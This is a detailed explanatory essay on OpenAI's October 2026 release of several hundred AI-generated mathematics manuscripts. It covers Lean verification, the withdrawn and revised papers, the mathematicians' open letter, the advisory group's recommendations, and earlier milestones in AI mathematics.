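One way to find such errors is to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, since a forgotten condition often makes a hard theorem trivial or false. The audit's instructions to its AI reviewer suggest this, along with checking the theorem and its definitions for subtle mistakes. The size of OpenAI's formalizations is mildly reassuring, because a model would probably not need so much code to exploit a slip in the wording. The proof for the Unique Games Conjecture takes 475 files, and the one for family 293, on subspaces that certain operators leave in place, draws on 1,108. But size can't rule out a statement that is slightly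 weaker than the original and still hard to prove.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that examines a paper and its Lean files together. An ordinary program traces what each formal proof depends on and picks out the formal theorems that might correspond to a theorem in the paper. A language model then judges whether the meanings match. The program gives the same answer every time, but deciding whether meanings match is a judgment, even when a human does it.

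On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Xie's survey partly addressed this. Of the 19 families with a headline formalization, Xie rated the statements of 17 as faithful. The other two were the Mahler conjectures, for which Xie's original assessment covered only the symmetric version, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose short statement Leech and colleagues had already discussed. AI did the initial reading for the survey, so it would still be worth having a specialist read the same statements, especially for families such as 103.

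### Results without a Lean proof

About 420 of the 719 top-line results had no Lean proof in early October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". 机器之心 advises readers to treat every unformalized result as only a claim.

This group isn't uniform, however. A five-page argument built on well-known theorems is much easier to check by hand than one that needs a large calculation. Xie describes three families of the second kind:

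- **The Haldane gap (family 268).** The proof that certain chains of magnetic particles have an energy gap is computer-assisted, and OpenAI supplies a checking program in Python. Anyone can run the program, but someone also has to confirm that it tests the right inequalities.
- **Unbiased measurements (family 266).** In quantum mechanics, two measurements are mutually unbiased if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other. For systems with six basic states, physicists knew how to construct three such measurements and could not rule out as many as seven. The family's headline result is that three is the maximum. Lean confirms only that there are at most five. Getting from five to three relies on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with margins of error that the paper proves by hand.
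- **The Kervaire invariant at the prime 3 (family 309).** Topologists have an infinite list of possible elements in the groups that classify maps between spheres. The manuscript says that exactly three of them exist, those numbered 0, 2 and 3. Its proof has about 1,700 lines of calculation. Several intermediate results are known only up to an unspecified nonzero factor, although a later step depends on a sign. One part solves for 23,384 unknowns, and the paper comes with no code for reproducing this.

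Family 309 is therefore much riskier to build on than family 266, where Lean has confirmed part of the answer. You can't see this from the Lean share alone, because neither family has a formal proof of its main result.

### Withdrawals and repairs

The manuscript with the sign error was "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", dated 18 September 2026. It argued that the Hodge conjecture holds for Weil classes on certain abelian eightfolds (abelian varieties of dimension eight). These classes are named after André Weil, who pointed out in 1977 that the conjecture looked especially doubtful for them.

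Two more manuscripts, both about K3 surfaces (for example, smooth surfaces defined by one equation of degree four), used a construction that depended on the same argument. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew all three manuscripts within a day. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

The withdrawals remove the proofs but don't show that the theorems are false. Other work in the release may cover some of the same cases. Family 032 concerns all abelian varieties with complex multiplication, which include some eightfolds, and its proof doesn't use the withdrawn work. The catalogue still had 372 families after the withdrawals, so the affected families probably contained other manuscripts.

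OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts over the same days. According to 金融界, it repaired some proofs, corrected the wording of some theorems, clarified what some results assumed or depended on, and replaced one outdated citation. Other reports often describe all 14 revisions as repaired proofs. OpenAI also updated the references in 13 manuscripts. A spokesperson told reporters that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it.

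The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the original 722. The share with errors is at least this high, since specialists could have read only a small part of the release within a few days.

The problems found in those days led to 14 revisions and three withdrawals, so most were fixable. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. But a human author usually knows the argument well enough to repair it, while a reader of these manuscripts may have to reconstruct it first.

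### Confirmations and proofs by other people

Later work has confirmed two of the most famous results in number theory. OpenAI's theorem in family 003 already had a Lean proof, so the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis added little certainty to it. Sun's November theorem added more to OpenAI's negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, which had no Lean proof. It reaches the same answer by a more direct route.

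In a few cases, people had reached the answer before the release. In September, Minzer and two students posted a proof of the theorem in family 106 on coloring three-colorable networks. Another case is family 297, on Naimark's problem about C\*-algebras, which are systems of operators on a possibly infinite-dimensional space. In 1951 Mark Naimark asked whether a C\*-algebra with essentially only one irreducible way of acting on a space must be the algebra of compact operators, the ones that finite matrices can approximate. Charles Akemann and Nik Weaver constructed a counterexample in 2004, but they had to assume diamond, an axiom that goes beyond standard set theory.

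OpenAI's proof constructs an exception without diamond and has a Lean formalization. Xie found that a September 2026 paper by Tanaka had already constructed one, and the OpenAI manuscript doesn't cite it. Tanaka's exception appears to be smaller. Xie thinks OpenAI's construction could probably be shortened to match it, but neither the manuscript nor the survey proves this. Family 297 is therefore a full and correct solution to a problem that was no longer open when OpenAI published it.

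Family 325, on Crouzeix's conjecture, partly overlaps with human work. The numerical range of a matrix *A* is the set of values *x*\**Ax* for all vectors *x* of length 1. The conjecture says that for any polynomial *p*, the norm of *p*(*A*), the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most twice the largest absolute value of *p* on that range. The factor 2 can't be any smaller. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere has norm 1, and its numerical range is a disc of radius 1/2 around zero, so the two sides are equal when *p*(*z*) = *z*.

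Michel Crouzeix and César Palencia had proved the inequality with the factor 1 + √2, about 2.41. In 2026, preprints by Jin, by Lorist and Schwenninger, and by Luo all proved it with the factor 2, so human mathematicians have a claim to the original conjecture. OpenAI's contribution is a stronger version that allows the coefficients of the polynomial to be matrices too. Lorist and Schwenninger had explained that neither their argument nor Jin's extends directly to that case, because both rely on two matrices giving the same product in either order. Family 325 avoids this by measuring size differently, and it has a Lean formalization for matrices of every size and for operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

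More often, the earlier work supplies a method rather than the theorem. Family 362 proves that solutions of the equations for a very hot, electrically charged gas stay smooth forever. Its central estimate is related to 2025 work by Cheverry and Ibrahim, which Xie found cited six times in the summary of the model's reasoning but never in the paper. Similarly, the reasoning summary for the proof of the Mézard–Parisi formula in family 221 names two earlier papers that are missing from the manuscript. Lean can't detect these omissions because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of its steps.

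## How OpenAI presented the results and how mathematicians answered

In its release-day announcement, OpenAI promised to improve "the citations, mathematical exposition, and presentation of the results" in future releases. It soon updated the references in 13 of the October manuscripts, but it has left other people to do most of the work of tracing ideas to their sources and explaining the arguments.

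### The announcement and the repository

The announcement has seven short paragraphs. It contains no theorem, no count of solved problems and no mathematician's name. OpenAI describes the contents as "a broad range of new mathematical results" and sends readers to GitHub for the rest.

The repository contains a PDF catalogue of all the families, the dated manuscripts, the Lean files and a public history file in which OpenAI records changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, adds that each paper has its own citation block and that every earlier version stays public. If OpenAI adds a condition to a theorem after a mathematician has cited it, readers can still see which version the mathematician relied on.

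OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, 1.4% of the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these "reasoning traces", because each is a compressed account of the model's attempts. A full trace could show how many approaches failed and what the model had looked up, but a summary contains only what a person or program selected. The summaries are still useful, since Xie found that two of them name earlier work the corresponding papers don't cite.

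An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection*'s account of the repository's README file. The announcement's author line reads "OpenAI". A person edited the write-up of the zeta function result to make it easier to read, but OpenAI doesn't name an editor in the announcement, or anyone who vouches for a particular proof.

OpenAI consulted nine mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), about the release. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the custom in mathematics that authors should understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. OpenAI has accepted some of this responsibility by promising to fix errors quickly and withdrawing three papers within a day, but it did not claim that anyone at the company understands all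 719 manuscripts.

### "Results" and "problems solved"

In a 21 September post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI wrote that the model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems". The October announcement, two weeks later, doesn't use the words "solved" or "resolved". The later wording is more accurate, because more than a third of the families in the release don't fully resolve a problem. OpenAI also warned that some results without a Lean proof could have issues, and it didn't claim to have won any of the remaining Millennium prizes.

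Some coverage claimed more. Palazzolo's article was titled "How OpenAI Beat Math", and Cawley (2026), in *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, referred to "AI's solving of iconic math problems". That description fits the Unique Games Conjecture, but many readers will think first of the Riemann hypothesis, which the October release left open. TechSpot was clearer, reporting advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems and adding that OpenAI had not necessarily solved them. Dent's headline accurately described "hundreds more results on major math problems".

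OpenAI itself described problems as solved in September, so the press did not invent that wording. Even critics of the October release called the manuscripts purported solutions.

### The open letter of September

Much of the argument about the release happened before it came out. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett) dates the letter to a week after the Navier–Stokes result. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted the letter under the same title and explained that it came out of a week of discussions and that the group decided it was too urgent to consult more widely. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

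*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (刘, 2026) explains why the signatories object to using important open problems as a benchmark, although they accept that language models can now solve such problems in many fields. In their view, a famous problem is valuable mainly because people have usually needed a new idea to solve it. Other mathematicians then explain the idea in talks and simplify it until it is fit for a textbook. The number of problems solved was therefore a reasonable measure of how much mathematicians had come to understand. Once a company tries to make that number as large as possible, it can grow without a matching growth in understanding, and the field may get a long list of true-or-false answers with few ideas that anyone can use.

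The signatories also complained that some companies had announced AI solutions in a hurry, without properly writing them up, identifying what was new and citing earlier work. They linked this to serious problems of credit and plagiarism. Their other main concern was training. Professors give students problems partly so that they learn to do research, and this may stop working if the answer is available in an afternoon. The signatories still thought AI could strengthen mathematics if the people who control it choose well.

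Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards for understanding, and even for a valid proof, have changed before. Mathematicians now accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to learn to interpret AI proofs in a similar way.

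The October results provide some early evidence for both sides. Nguyen could cite Liu's analysis of the zeta function proof, which appeared within four days. The signatories could cite the Partition Principle paper, because Karagila couldn't make out its strategy at a first look. The zeta function proof may have been easier to follow partly because it combines techniques that number theorists already knew.

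### How OpenAI's advisers came together

OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred to set up their own group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to the group's website. Its nine members include the physicist Edward Witten and the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. Gowers had not signed the open letter and had published his reasons.

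The members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company whose models could have a large effect on mathematics. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and helps with computing, legal questions and communications.

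AGMAI's first task was to advise on how to publish the more than 100 results that OpenAI claimed in September. It asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the release.

### What the advisers asked for and what OpenAI did

OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's recommendations. TechSpot reported that OpenAI said it "followed" them, which is a stronger claim. The main requests compare with the release as follows:

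| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that it would continue | Not met |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" | Not met |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published ten at most | Partly met at best |
| Publish at least summarized reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries | Partly met |
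| State the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave one average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository | Not met |
| Keep a record of later changes | Kept earlier versions and a history file | Met |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized 42% of top-line results | Partly met |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Promised to do better next time | Partly met |
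| Provide one document covering all the results | Published the overview | Met |
| Say how many problems the model failed to solve and how the lab chose them | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted | Partly met |
| Fund work on human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs | Promised |

Rewriting 722 papers so that a specialist can enjoy reading them would be hard to do in a week, even with a strong model. AGMAI allowed for this by asking labs only to do their best on exposition and citations.

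But a week was plenty of time to copy prompts into a file or to say which lists or books the problems came from. OpenAI presumably chose not to, and its announcement gave no reason. It may have wanted to protect its methods or to keep the unsolved problems for testing later models. Testing would be a fairly good reason to withhold the list of failures, but not the prompts for problems the model has already solved.

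It is unclear whether OpenAI published any prompts. Leech and colleagues count ten, for the same ten results that have reasoning summaries. OpenAI's announcement and Constantin's description of the repository mention only the summaries. Both accounts could be right if the summaries include the prompts. Xie's description of the summary for the Unique Games family supports this, because it includes the subject of the original prompt. Either way, at least 709 of the 719 manuscripts have no public prompt, although AGMAI had asked for the prompts behind every result.

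The missing prompts also make it hard to test OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. For most of the release, only OpenAI can read the prompts, count the failed runs or repeat a successful one. The statement may well be true. The low average cost is consistent with it, but OpenAI also supplied that figure.

The three-hour average measures computing, expressed as the equivalent use of a commercial product. It doesn't measure how long the model worked on a problem, because many processors can run at once, and it doesn't include a price. A figure for each result would have shown which problems were hard for the model, and mathematicians could then have compared this with how hard people had found them.

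AGMAI wanted the papers kept in a repository that an AI lab didn't run, with a permanent identifier for citing each paper and, ideally, a place for comments. OpenAI's GitHub repository partly meets these requests with citation blocks and a version history. But OpenAI can still rearrange or remove the files, and mathematicians who build on the results will need them for decades. OpenAI said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines, so it apparently knew that GitHub did not.

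Besides a formal proof that the checker accepts, AGMAI asked for a separate challenge file stating the theorem, and said that data linking each formal theorem to its counterpart in the paper would help. OpenAI's repository uses challenge files. Where formalization would take too long, AGMAI preferred that a lab publish anyway and state clearly what it had checked. By this standard, leaving some existing Lean proofs out of the catalogue is a worse fault than publishing results without Lean proofs.

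AGMAI asked for money and asked that existing nonprofit institutions, not the labs, decide how to spend it. OpenAI said it would fund the workshops and promised details "in the near future", but it didn't say who would choose the topics or speakers.

### Whether to test and publish at all

Of AGMAI's requests, OpenAI openly turned down the one to stop. Constantin quotes AGMAI's reason for it, which was that private models risk "creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". For example, a doctoral student could spend three years on a conjecture, and a lab employee could then give it to a model that the student isn't allowed to use and publish first.

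OpenAI gives its case for continuing in only a few sentences. It wants scientists to have its strongest tools, it is working to release the model responsibly, and it says it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics "so we can accelerate developing the tools to advance those fields". In September it had written that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications. The speed of the model's improvement surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, which led to discussions about how to tell the field in time for it to adapt.

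This is a good argument for telling mathematicians what the model can do, but a less convincing defense of testing a private model on problems that other people are working on. A lab could instead use theorems that mathematicians proved after the model's training data ends, provided the model can't look up the papers. This would measure much the same ability and leave the open problems alone. However, it would be a weaker test of whether a model can go beyond what people have managed, and there are few very hard recent theorems.

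Releasing the model would remove much of the unfairness, since the student could then use it too. OpenAI gave no release date in the announcement. A release would not address AGMAI's other main concern, that proofs are arriving faster than people can understand them. If thousands of mathematicians had the model, they would probably use it to produce many more proofs than OpenAI did.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) was more critical. In a statement the day after the release (AHM, *Statements*, 2026), it called the posting of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and accused the company of ignoring the "central premise" of the advisers' position, which was the request to end private testing. The statement also appeared as a guest post on Tao's blog, with a note that Tao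 had used AI to convert the file.

AHM is right that the advisers put this request first and that OpenAI refused it, but calling it the "central premise" goes too far. AGMAI wrote the rest of its recommendations for labs that continue testing, and its first principle is that a lab with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. OpenAI had such results by 21 September at the latest. Keeping them private would have gone against that principle and left mathematicians working on problems without knowing that a proof already existed.

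AHM and AGMAI differ in substance as well as tone. AHM holds that publishing in this way harms mathematics and that cooperation lends the practice respectability. AGMAI objects to how the labs get their results, but wants everyone to have those results once they exist.

### Reactions to the release

On 8 October, Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI, published a collection called "100 reactions to 100 solutions". Leech and colleagues link to Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's contribution when they suggest that 6 October may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, more than three dozen mathematicians described the release in words like "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented". The summary adds that other people will have to do the work of checking the papers,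 and that the release affects careers.

The strongest praise was for particular theorems. Alex Kontorovich said that a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for the zeta function result. He was judging the theorem's importance, and you can agree with him and still think that OpenAI should have published its prompts.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training, and that its description of the procedure would never pass peer review. He asks whether the model wrote each whole proof before checking it in Lean, or alternated between writing and checking. Without an answer, he argues, nobody can tell whether the model is a step toward general intelligence or a system that works only where a computer can check the output.

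Marcus, who wrote in a hurry before a flight, goes too far in saying that nothing is known about the failure rate. OpenAI had given the number of problems attempted, which allows at least a rough estimate. The question about Lean is a good one. More than half of the top-line results had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI published them, so in those cases the model can't simply have kept trying until the checker accepted a full formal proof. But it may still have learned to write proofs by training on ones that Lean had checked. If so, the results would be weaker evidence about subjects that have no such checker, which is what worries Marcus.

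According to a reader's comment under his essay, the mathematician Bryna Kra disliked the use of GitHub in place of the normal scientific process and criticized "math by tweet and math by press release". AGMAI had similarly asked labs not to treat mathematical results as marketing for their models.

### Later in October

On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mostly makes recommendations for mathematicians' own institutions. It says that universities should change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly, and that funders should prioritize students and people early in their careers. The participants also want the community to build its own connected repositories.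 Future AI results could then be posted somewhere other than a company's GitHub page.

The participants want subject experts to guide the building of formal proof libraries that others can reuse. OpenAI's Lean files can show that a theorem is true, but obfuscated names like those in family 103 make code hard for others to build on. The participants also favor lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians, whereas AHM had called for an end to work with OpenAI.

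By 27 October AGMAI was publicly asking OpenAI to release an unpublished piece of work immediately, according to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) that quotes the request. OpenAI had asked certain scientists to lead the work and had held back publication until the Lean proof was complete. AGMAI replied that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. Since the Lean proof was now finished, the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

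## How the release compares with earlier batches of problems solved by AI

The October release came a year after an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten supposedly open problems, all of which already had published solutions. At that time, AI systems were finding forgotten answers to Erdős problems. Within twelve months, they had solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium problems. The progress in between is hard to measure because each batch drew on different problems and most developers didn't say how many problems they had tried.

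### October 2025: ten answers from the library

Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that "GPT-5 found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. He later deleted the post. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

The mistake came from misreading the word "open". On Bloom's website it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one, according to a description quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). A solution may still exist in an old paper that uses different terms. Finding ten such solutions is useful to anyone who maintains such a list, but no open problems were solved.

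### January 2026: Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind reported its results in much more detail. From 2 to 9 December 2025 it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that works in ordinary language, not in Lean, and 212 of its answers passed. Mathematicians set 12 of these aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

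- 137 had fundamental errors.
- 50 were valid mathematics but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one.
- 13 answered the intended question.

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 into four classes:

| Class | What Aletheia did | Erdős problems | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Partial solution | Found the first known answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 | 2 |
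| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution by itself, but the literature already had one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Literature identification | Found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Only the first two classes contain anything new, so Aletheia made new progress on four of 700 problems, or 0.6%. The team thought none of the four solutions would make a research paper alone, and that some were at the level of student exercises for someone who knows the literature. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. Problem 1051 was the most interesting, and mathematicians later worked with Aletheia to turn its solution into a more general theorem and a paper.

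The hardest step was finding out whether a solution was new. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four because people found earlier solutions, not because of mathematical errors. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had also found the remaining solutions but hadn't thought them worth publishing.

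Five mathematicians read Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051 and couldn't agree on whether to accept it. Four did, but the fifth thought that one deduction, described as standard in the answer, needed a proof. The paper therefore presents the output of a different run.

Nobody has audited the October release in this way. Most of its problems are much better known, so a forgotten solution is less likely, but Xie surveyed only 38 families and still found that another mathematician had solved one of them, on Naimark's problem, a month earlier. Checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't have revealed that, or any of Aletheia's rediscoveries.

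### February 2026: First Proof

First Proof was a challenge of ten research questions. The specialists who set them had already found the answers but hadn't published them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted the attempts on 14 February. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the proofs (for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were very likely correct. It had also believed its proof for problem 2 was correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

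The First Proof questions were open in the sense that no answers had been published, but somebody had already answered each one with existing methods. An ordinary open problem, such as Barnette's conjecture, might have needed techniques that nobody had invented. The First Proof questions were also easier than most famous conjectures. A couple had been open for years before their authors solved them, but OpenAI estimated that an academic department with the right specialists could solve many of the ten in a week.

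The challenge did have a fixed list of problems, so the score can be given as a fraction of the whole list, at least five out of ten. But OpenAI wrote that the process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. Its staff sometimes told the model to retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand steps after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The model was also still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that.

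### May 2026: the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane. A good arrangement starts from a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, two points are √65 apart if their horizontal and vertical distances are 1 and 8, or 4 and 7, in either order, because 1 + 64 and 16 + 49 are both 65. A point well inside the grid therefore has 16 others at that distance. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, you get about 8*n* pairs. Replacing 65 with larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways gives still more pairs.

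The best grids give about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs for some constant *C*. The exponent moves toward 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The best upper bound, from 1984, was a multiple of *n*<sup>4/3</sup>. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture, meaning that some arrangements keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, however large *n* gets.

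*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026), a summary of the company's post, reports that OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. The model's proof uses infinite class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory for building an endless sequence of larger number systems. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks and used related techniques on other problems. One paper showed that the sum-product conjecture, a well-known problem about numbers, is false for the real numbers.

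In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said that mathematicians had probably made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it. She thinks the experts who later studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The result is still important, but her explanation suggests that a model can gain an advantage just by trying both to prove and to disprove a conjecture.

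Having learned from its experience the previous October, OpenAI published remarks by mathematicians, including Wood and Bloom, alongside the proof. It still did not disclose the size of the Erdős collection or the number of failures, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

### July 2026: the Jacobian conjecture and Anthropic's other results

The next famous conjecture resolved with AI was the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Adamczewski and Bloom record that on 19 July Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample and said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

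The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939. In three dimensions, it concerns maps that use polynomials to turn three numbers into three new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map doesn't fold or flatten space near any point. The conjecture was that another set of polynomials can then always undo the map. A map that sends two different points to the same place can't be undone, so you can check a counterexample by calculating one determinant and the images of two points. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension, but it doesn't cover two dimensions.

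Anthropic also worked on the Riemann hypothesis before October. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that an unreleased research version of Claude improved a bound related to the hypothesis, which people had worked on for decades. Claude used 31 million output tokens over a day and a half and coordinated about 60 subagents. After a first run failed, Anthropic staff told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and to "believe in yourself".

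These are single results, and it is unknown how many other conjectures Anthropic's staff tried. Google's largest disclosed effort on open problems in this period was Aletheia. Google's earlier medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, like OpenAI's 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, came from problems whose answers the organizers already knew.

### August 2026: ten advances

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It selected problems on which nobody had made progress toward the main result for at least a decade:

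- **Geometry:** upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and Ehrhart's conjecture on the largest convex body whose center of mass is its only interior grid point.
- **Coding theory:** exponentially better bounds on the size of error-correcting codes.
- **Group theory and operator algebras:** the existence of non-sofic groups, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.
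- **Computer science:** lower bounds for computing the permanent, a theorem on repeated quantum games, and a hardness result for the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography.
- **Combinatorics:** a lower bound for multicolor Ramsey numbers, which resolves Erdős problem 183, and results on two conjectures about forbidden patterns in networks, which resolve problems 146 and 180.

The three Erdős problems count as two of the ten results because OpenAI combined problems 146 and 180. (Erdős problem 180 is unrelated to family 180 in the October catalogue, which is about Barnette's conjecture.) Problem 183 is about networks in which every two nodes are linked and each link is colored, and how many nodes such a network needs to guarantee a triangle of a single color. With two colors, the minimum is six. Astra showed that the minimum grows faster than any exponential function of the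 number of colors.

At least three of the ten improve bounds on quantities whose exact values remain unknown, as do some results in the October release. Two of the topics recur in that release, where family 197 gives another non-sofic group and family 108 gives a different lower bound for the permanent.

#### What the $2,000 covered

OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 is for the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which works out to about $200 per result. Scientific American also reported it as a total, but Willison took it to be the cost of each problem.

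The price covers only the searches that succeeded, not the problems Astra failed to solve. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro Ameneiro of the University of Santiago de Compostela compared this to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not the cost of all the others. The price also doesn't appear to include the manuscripts, which people prepared with the model's help, or the Lean proofs that the model wrote afterward. OpenAI priced the tokens at the rates for Sol, an existing model, because Astra wasn't on sale yet.

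OpenAI also tried other major problems without success, including Millennium problems, according to Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Brown didn't say how many. In September theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor from a mathematics blog that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems", which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. If the rumor were true and every attempt had cost $200, the total would have been $100,000, or $10,000 for each of the ten solutions, and the success rate would have been 2%.

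#### Checking, and a test with another model

All ten results came with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the formal proofs have no gaps. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness and published the model's account of how it found each solution, but not the prompts.

The papers had been checked, but they still weren't easy to learn from. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of the theorem on quantum games. In these games, two players who can't communicate try to give matching answers, and the theorem concerns how fast their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. Yuen showed that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially. thezvi quotes Yuen's complaint that the paper has pages of routine definitions and introduces the crucial step deep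 inside "without any fuss or fanfare". Moshkovitz and Karagila had similar trouble with the October manuscripts.

Within a day, Alpöge had found his own solutions to five of the ten with Claude Fable. He used a generic prompt and gave the model no internet access. By his numbering, these were the results on Connes's conjecture, the permanent, quantum games, the closest vector problem and Ehrhart's conjecture. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. The mathematician Elliot Glazer concluded that Astra wasn't a great leap beyond Sol, and that the ten results came from OpenAI's concerted effort to get the most out of its models.

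Fable, an older model from another company, solved half of the problems Alpöge gave it, which is good evidence that OpenAI's choice of problems mattered a great deal. But this doesn't show that Fable was half as good as Astra, because Alpöge used problems that he knew an AI had just solved. On the full list of problems that OpenAI started with, whose length is unknown, Fable's success rate might have been close to Astra's or far below it, and only a test of both models on that list could tell. Yuen's experience, on the other hand, is weak evidence that the model mattered, since he had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem a month earlier and it hadn't got far.

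### September 2026: Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of any of the company's mathematical efforts. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its staff heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they had the model attempt all the open ones and a few other major questions.

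The work then went as follows:

1. Groups of agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier question, the same one for fluids without viscosity, and showed that such flows can break down.
3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the result for fluids without viscosity.
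4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.
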